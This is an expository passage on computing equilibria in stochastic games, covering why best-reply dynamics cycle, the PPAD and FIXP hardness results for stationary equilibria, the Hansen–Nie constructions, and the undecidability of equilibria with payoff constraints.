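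For single-class games under average payoffs, the same methods can find equilibria of the discounted game with γ close to 1. The earlier error bound then limits how much a player can gain by deviating from such an equilibrium when payoffs are averaged.

### Why repeated best replies can cycle

A more obvious method is to let the players take turns switching to a best reply. In the keep-or-send game at γ = 3/4, they then cycle endlessly through the four pure profiles, in the same order as under average payoffs.

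Moving only part of the way towards a best reply can help. If both players do this at the same rate in very small steps, the profile spirals towards the equilibrium. Each time player 1's probability of sending rises through 5/6, player 2's is closer to 1/3. If both players keep at first, the gap between player 2's probability and 1/3 at those times is successively 0.333, 0.119 and 0.072.

Small steps do not work in every game. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, study players who estimate the payoffs of their actions from experience and move gradually towards the best one. Their analysis assumes that every transition has positive probability, and measures how closely the players' incentives match those of a common objective. The process ends in a set of profiles where this objective is at least as high as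 its lowest value among certain approximate equilibria. The guarantee is stronger when the players' incentives are closer to those of the common objective.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested how often Shapley's procedure, extended to games that are not zero-sum, fails to find a stationary equilibrium. They generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. In nearly half of the failures, the game had no pure stationary equilibrium. In the others, one existed but the procedure did not find it. In 26% of the simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions, none of the variants they tried converged.

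### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Two complexity classes describe the difficulty of these problems. *PPAD* contains the search problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. *FIXP* contains those that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function that may also multiply and divide variables, so problems in FIXP can have irrational solutions. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

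For discounted stationary equilibria, the main results are:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| ε-equilibrium, for small ε | PPAD-complete |
| Exact equilibrium, two players taking turns | PPAD-complete |
| Exact equilibrium, four players taking turns | at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |
| Exact equilibrium, any number of players | FIXP-complete |

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved the last result by adapting Takahashi's existence proof. The hardness holds even for games with a single state, whose stationary equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a one-shot game.

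Hansen and Nie settled the two-player turn-taking case in October 2025. They first look for the equilibrium payoffs and then recover the strategies by solving linear equations. In the keep-or-send game, player 1's equilibrium payoff from state 2 is 37/24. Player 1 gets 15/8 if player 2 keeps and 7/8 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability y, then 15/8 − y = 37/24, so y = 1/3. Recovering the strategies requires the payoffs from both states and actions, because two games with different equilibria can have the same action payoffs, as Zinkevich and colleagues had shown.

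To find the equilibrium payoffs, Hansen and Nie let the non-choosing player's payoff lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values that the choosing player's best actions give. Some mixture of those actions produces any payoff in this range, so the fixed-point problem can be stated without multiplying probabilities by payoffs. A two-player turn-taking game with rational data therefore always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, a single mixture must produce the right payoffs for both non-choosing players at once, so a separate range for each is not enough.

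The problem remains hard even when a small error is allowed. With γ = 1/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, Hansen and Nie prove that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. This holds even if two players strictly alternate and have at most two actions in each state.

The proof turns a logical circuit into a game. Each value in the circuit becomes a state with actions 0 and 1. A probability of action 1 below about 0.049 represents 0, one above about 0.931 represents 1, and anything in between is undetermined. In the state for a "not" gate, action 1 gives the player a fixed reward, and action 0 moves the game to the input state, where the player's reward rises with the other player's probability of choosing 1. The player therefore chooses 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when it is 0. Similar constructions represent the other parts of the circuit, so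 any sufficiently accurate equilibrium gives a solution to a problem known to be PPAD-complete.

Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. The players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass to the next player. In one of these games, each player passes with probability about 0.919, whose exact value involves √2.

With a fourth player, the game can encode the *SQRTSUM* problem, which asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most t, where the aᵢ and t are positive integers. The fourth player chooses between a fixed reward and entering one of several three-player games at random. The expected payoff from entering depends on the sum of the square roots, and the fixed reward depends on t, so the fourth player's choice shows whether the sum or t is larger. A separate polynomial-time test checks whether they are equal. Comparing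 the sum with t is difficult because they can be very close without being equal, and telling them apart may then require many digits.

An easier goal is an equilibrium in which a mediator recommends actions based on the state and possibly the stage, and players decide whether to follow the recommendations before seeing them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that players can learn approximate equilibria of this kind in polynomial time.

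### Asking for particular payoffs

A modeller may want an equilibrium in which every player's payoff lies in a given range, such as at least 1/2. Brice (2025) notes in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that whether such an equilibrium exists is undecidable for stochastic games, even when only terminal states give rewards, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every game. The result concerns players who maximise expected payoffs and whose strategies may depend on the whole history of play.

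It does not apply if the players may use only stationary strategies. A stationary profile consists of finitely many probabilities, so the equilibrium and payoff conditions can be written as polynomial equations and inequalities, if necessary with a separate system for each choice of the actions in use. Algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution, though they may take very long. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) studies this version for turn-taking games. Requiring exact best replies makes the problem much harder, so the paper also considers profiles that meet the payoff constraints and leave each player within ε of a best reply.
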